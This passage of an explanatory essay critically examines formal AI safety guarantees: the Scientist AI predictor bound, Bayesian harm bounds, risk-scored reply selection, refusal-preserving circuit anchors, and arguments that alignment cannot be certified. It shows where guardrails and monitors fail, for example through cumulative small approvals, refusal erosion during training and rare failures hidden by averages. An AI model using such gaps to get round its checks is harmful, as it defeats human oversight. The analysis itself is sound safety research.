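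This holds because the probability of a dangerous predictor is a sum over the bands. Each band contributes the probability that training is in that band, multiplied by the fraction of predictors there that are dangerous. Each fraction is at most C · R, and the probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the sum is at most C · R.

If at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous at the start, and training raises this fraction at most a thousandfold, then at most one training run in a million produces a dangerous predictor. This bound applies to training runs, not to individual answers. If a run does produce a dangerous predictor, every user of that predictor is exposed.

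The proof would work for any set of predictors and any division into bands, since it doesn't use honesty, the posterior or the guardrail. Even if a training process always produces a dangerous predictor, the theorem applies as long as there are finitely many bands and training reaches only kinds of predictor that were possible at the start, because a finite C then exists. But in that case C · R is at least 1, so the bound is useless. The safety claim therefore depends on C and R being small, and Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once the premise about C is granted.

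### Does training favour dangerous predictors?

They argue that C is small because training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. The loss rewards agreement with P_n, and the rules exclude any reward for consequences.

Training can strongly favour a property that is not part of its loss. In the two-neuron network studied by Smorodinsky and colleagues, the exponential loss has no term for robustness, yet gradient descent moves the boundary toward the most robust position. This effect is helpful, but other effects of this kind are not guaranteed to be.

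Bengio and colleagues allow that training might favour predictors with certain gradients or curvature, and that these features might happen to correlate with danger. They expect the correlation to be weak, and suggest testing whether these features indicate which predictors within a band are dangerous. If they do, C may be large.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each through 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly judges safe. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 errors is 10^(−20,000).

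They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, the same parameters produce all the answers, so errors often occur together. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 underestimates the danger of emotional dependence in every conversation. Those predictors make all 10,000 errors, so R is at least 0.001, however many replies the harm requires.

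An appendix works out a less extreme case. It treats a predictor's errors as a random direction in a space of d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. On average, the share of the squared error that falls on those m dimensions is m/d. The probability of a share of v or more, where v is above that average, is at most

exp(−(d/2) · [v ln(v/b) + (1−v) ln((1−v)/(1−b))]), where b = m/d

With a million dimensions and m = 100, the average share is 0.01 percent. If a predictor is dangerous only when the share reaches 1 percent, the bound is below 10^(−7,800). If 0.02 percent is enough, the bound is about four in a billion. The result therefore depends heavily on how much coordination the harm needs, which nobody has measured for a real system. It also assumes that the errors have no preferred direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors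 lie along directions in which the loss is flat.

Measuring R directly would be very hard, and the paper concedes that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a billion predictors in a band is dangerous, testers would have to draw about three billion at random from that band and find none dangerous. Random starting parameters almost never give a low loss, so testers could hardly draw any predictors from the low-loss bands, which matter most. For example, a network that guessed the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions would get them all right about once in 10^301 tries. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

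### When the posterior itself is unsafe

The theorem measures harm by P_n, which can be wrong about the world. Suppose a new drug damages the liver, but nothing in the training data suggests it. P_n then gives the damage a low probability, so a predictor whose answers lead doctors to prescribe the drug doesn't count as dangerous. The paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for P_n to reflect the relevant hazards.

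A guarded system could exceed the limit A_safe even if its predictor Q equals P_n, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. With α = 0.01, it could approve 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of H by almost 0.01. If these increases add up, the total is close to 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a risk of one in a million to about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guarded system stays within A_safe when Q equals P_n. If that assumption is false, predictors close to P_n may be dangerous too, and R could be near 1.

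For readers who doubt that C is small, the paper offers a simpler result that doesn't need C or R. As Q approaches P_n, the deployed system's risk approaches the risk it would have with P_n itself. This result assumes that training gets close to the global minimum of J. Requiring that minimum to be unique doesn't ensure this, since descent can still diverge to infinity. Another difficulty is that if releasing an answer raises the log-odds by exactly α, the guardrail's cutoff, an arbitrarily small error in Q can change the decision.

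The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor or several Predictors that interact.

### A Bayesian bound on real harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper by Bengio and others, takes the more direct approach of bounding the probability of harm under the true hypothesis about the world. It assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers.

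Bayes' rule leads to a simple bound of this kind. Let p be the probability of harm under the true hypothesis and w the posterior probability of that hypothesis. The learner's predicted probability of harm is an average over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so it is at least w · p. Therefore

p ≤ predicted harm / w

We don't know w because we don't know which hypothesis is true, but w is unlikely to become very small. When the data come from the true hypothesis, 1/w doesn't rise on average as the data arrive. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of w ever falling below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

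For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95 percent probability that w never falls below 0.0005. In that case, if a guardrail blocks every action whose predicted probability of harm is above one in ten million, the true risk of each permitted action is at most one in 5,000.

A guardrail could instead consider every hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least 0.0005 and use the highest risk estimate among them. With the same 95 percent probability, the true hypothesis is always on this list, so the true risk never exceeds the estimate the guardrail uses. But the list can contain up to 2,000 hypotheses, and a high estimate from any one of them could block a useful action.

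Both guarantees fail without realizability. For example, a learner might have only two hypotheses, that a valve fails 0.1 percent of the time or that it fails 1 percent of the time. The valve actually fails 0.1 percent of the time in warm weather and 30 percent in frost. After enough summer data, the learner is almost certain of the 0.1 percent hypothesis, so on the first frosty day it predicts a risk of about 0.1 percent instead of 30 percent. The true hypothesis has a weight of zero, so the bound would require dividing by zero.

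A weaker guarantee may still hold, because the bound can replace the true hypothesis with any hypothesis that assigns the action at least as high a risk as the true one does. If a third hypothesis had predicted frequent failures in frost, its weight could serve as w even if its other details were wrong. But Ville's inequality doesn't keep the weight of a false hypothesis from becoming small, so earlier data might already have made this weight negligible.

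Scientist AI meets the realizability requirement by considering a very broad class of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues allow causal models written in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length, and favour shorter descriptions. In such a large class, the true hypothesis may start with a tiny weight. If its description takes 1,000 bits and each bit halves the prior probability, it starts at about 10^(−301). With δ = 0.05, a predicted harm of 10^(−304) would then guarantee only that the true risk is below about 2 percent. Data may raise the weight enormously, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that. The theorem about bands avoids this problem by measuring harm by P_n, so it doesn't bound harm in the real world.

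### Choosing replies by a risk score

For existing language models, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, prove a more modest theorem. Their method takes several possible replies to a prompt, together with a safe fallback such as a refusal, and gives each one a score for helpfulness and a score for risk. It then assigns each reply a probability π_i so that the average helpfulness is as high as possible while

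Σ π_i · (s_i − s_fallback) ≤ T

Here s_i is the risk score of reply i, and T is the extra risk allowed. The system picks a reply at random with these probabilities. If no choice satisfies the limit, it gives the fallback.

The theorem assumes that every estimated risk score is within a known distance ε of its ideal value. If the average extra risk computed from the estimated scores is at most T − 2ε, then the average computed from the ideal scores is at most T. This holds because each term in the average is the difference between two scores, each off by at most ε, so the average is off by at most 2ε.

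The guarantee depends on knowing ε, the limit on the scoring error. In the basic version of the method, the language model judges whether its own reply is potentially harmful, and the score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "yes". If that probability is 0.001 for a harmful reply when the ideal value is 0.9, the score is wrong by 6.8. An ε large enough to cover this error lowers the allowed risk by 13.6, and the system will then almost always refuse. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh don't assume that the scores are accurate, and they present the guarantee as conditional. In their experiments they tuned T on a small sample from each task, which doesn't show how large the scoring errors can be.

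In Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's results, the method's safety depended heavily on which model scored the replies. One test used 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made replies. With LLaMA-2-7B as the scorer, the method chose a reply that fulfilled the unsafe request 5.1 percent of the time, compared with 27.2 percent for the best alternative. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 41.5 percent, worse than all six alternatives, which they attribute to poorly calibrated scores. With a separate safety classifier as the scorer, the method chose safe replies to 419 of the 440 requests, compared with 338 for the best fixed cutoff on the same scores.

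Even with perfect scores, the method can be much riskier than the fallback, because the limit applies to an average of logarithms. Suppose the fallback has a harm probability of 0.001, and the only other reply is very helpful but has a harm probability of 0.9. Their scores differ by ln(900), or about 6.8. With a limit of T = 0.7, the method can give the harmful reply about 10 percent of the time, because 0.1 × 6.8 is 0.68. The average probability of harm is then about 0.09, which is 91 times that of the fallback, rather than the factor of about 2 that e^0.7 might suggest. The theorem still holds, since it limits only the average score.

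### Keeping the features behind refusals fixed

Further training can make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, measured this in models trained on problems they generate themselves. After 500 training steps, one model, Qwen3-4B, refused 70 percent of 520 harmful requests, down from 99 percent.

To prevent this, they identify the internal features that contribute most to refusals, which make up less than 2 percent of the features they extract from the model. During training, a term called the anchor loss penalizes changes in these features. With this penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95 percent, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as without it. In a test of different penalty strengths, the one they chose kept refusals of harmless requests below 18 percent.

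Their theorem states that if the anchor loss is at most ε, the average probability of refusal on a chosen set of harmful prompts changes by at most C√ε. C depends on the number of anchored features, the limits on their size and how fast they change with the parameters. It is unrelated to the C in the Predictor theorem.

The theorem needs a further premise, that the anchored features alone determine whether the model refuses. For example, a model with one anchored feature f and an output weight a could refuse with probability 1/(1 + e^(−af)). With f = 2 and a = 2, it refuses 98 percent of the time. If training changes a to −2 and leaves f alone, it refuses 2 percent of the time. The anchor loss is still zero, so the theorem would rule out any change in the refusal rate. The stated assumptions allow this case because they cover the features but not how later layers use them.

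Liu and colleagues tested the link between the features and refusals by experiment. When they switched off the anchored features in a Llama model, the refusal rate fell from 96.2 to 48.7 percent, while changing randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. The anchored features clearly contribute to refusals, but so do other parts of the network, since the model still refused almost half the time without them.

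The anchor loss is also an average over one distribution of inputs, while the conclusion is about another, the set of harmful prompts. If harmful prompts make up 1 percent of the inputs and all the change in the features occurs on them, an anchor loss of 0.0001 corresponds to 0.01 on the harmful prompts, and the limit on the change in refusals is ten times weaker. If the inputs include no harmful prompts, the anchor loss doesn't limit how much the features can change on those prompts.

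### Rare failures behind a good average

An average can also stay the same while the most serious failures become certain. Suppose a model refuses each of 500 harmful prompts 99 percent of the time. After more training, it always refuses 495 of them and never refuses the other five. The average refusal rate is 99 percent both times, so even a bound of zero on the change in the average would allow this.

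Suppose an answer to one of those five prompts does 10,000 units of damage and an answer to any other prompt does one unit. If users send all prompts equally often, the expected damage per prompt rises from about 1 to 100. A developer who watched only the average refusal rate would see no change.

A small average anchor loss limits the loss on each prompt, but only weakly for rare prompts, as with a reward model's average error. If the theorem held for each prompt separately, the limit on the change in refusal for a prompt that makes up one in 500 inputs would be about 22 times weaker than the limit on the average change. For a prompt that makes up one in a billion inputs, it would be about 32,000 times weaker. For the same reason, a model with a small KL divergence from the original can give rare outputs with extreme rewards.

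### Can anyone certify alignment?

Such theorems can guide the design of training before anyone can verify their premises. The Predictor theorem gives developers reasons not to select models by the effects their answers have, and it identifies measurements that could show the design to be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues also suggest adding noise during training to dilute any accidental concentration of dangerous predictors, though they say its effect still needs study.

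Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that formal certification is impossible for systems that must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. The paper considers three properties of a verification procedure:

- It is sound if it never approves a misaligned system.
- It is complete if it approves every aligned one.
- It is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

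Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three. Part of the argument uses known results on computation. Checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no tractable method handles every case unless P = NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide every case. Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision.

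These results concern procedures that must work for every system, but a developer needs a proof for only one. People have proved that particular sorting programs are correct, which is Agarwal's own example of a successful proof, even though Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for deciding whether a program sorts correctly. Developers can likewise choose a network that is easy to verify, as Sirman and colleagues did for drug doses. Their verifier may reject many safe networks, as long as it never approves an unsafe one.

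The rest of Agarwal's argument is about testing. Suppose a system takes a number x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 only when x is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 give different outputs only when x is between those values. A tester who never tries an input in that range can't tell them apart, and any finite set of tests leaves some intervals untested.

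That does limit testing, but the paper's definition gives the verifier access to the system itself. A verifier that can read the parameters only has to check whether θ is at most 0.05. This check is sound, complete and fast for the whole family, even though each system has infinitely many inputs. Agarwal's experiment also shows that a proof can cover more than a list of tests. An interval-based verifier proved a property of a small network for every point in a box covering 49 percent of the safe region. It couldn't decide the boxes covering 64 percent or more because its bounds became too loose.

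The argument is stronger against safety claims that rest only on testing, which is how developers evaluate most language models. Agarwal asks developers to state which of the three properties they give up, which inputs the guarantee covers and what it leaves out. The Predictor theorem bounds how often training produces a dangerous predictor. It doesn't certify any particular predictor, so the impossibility results don't contradict it. But developers who tried to estimate R by sampling predictors would face the limits of testing again.

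All these approaches also need a definition of what the system must avoid or achieve. Agarwal assumes that a mathematical definition of alignment exists. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and say that a definition that withstands optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect H is acceptable in their design because training doesn't optimize for it, and only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. But if H leaves out some kind of harm, neither the guardrail nor the theorem protects against it.
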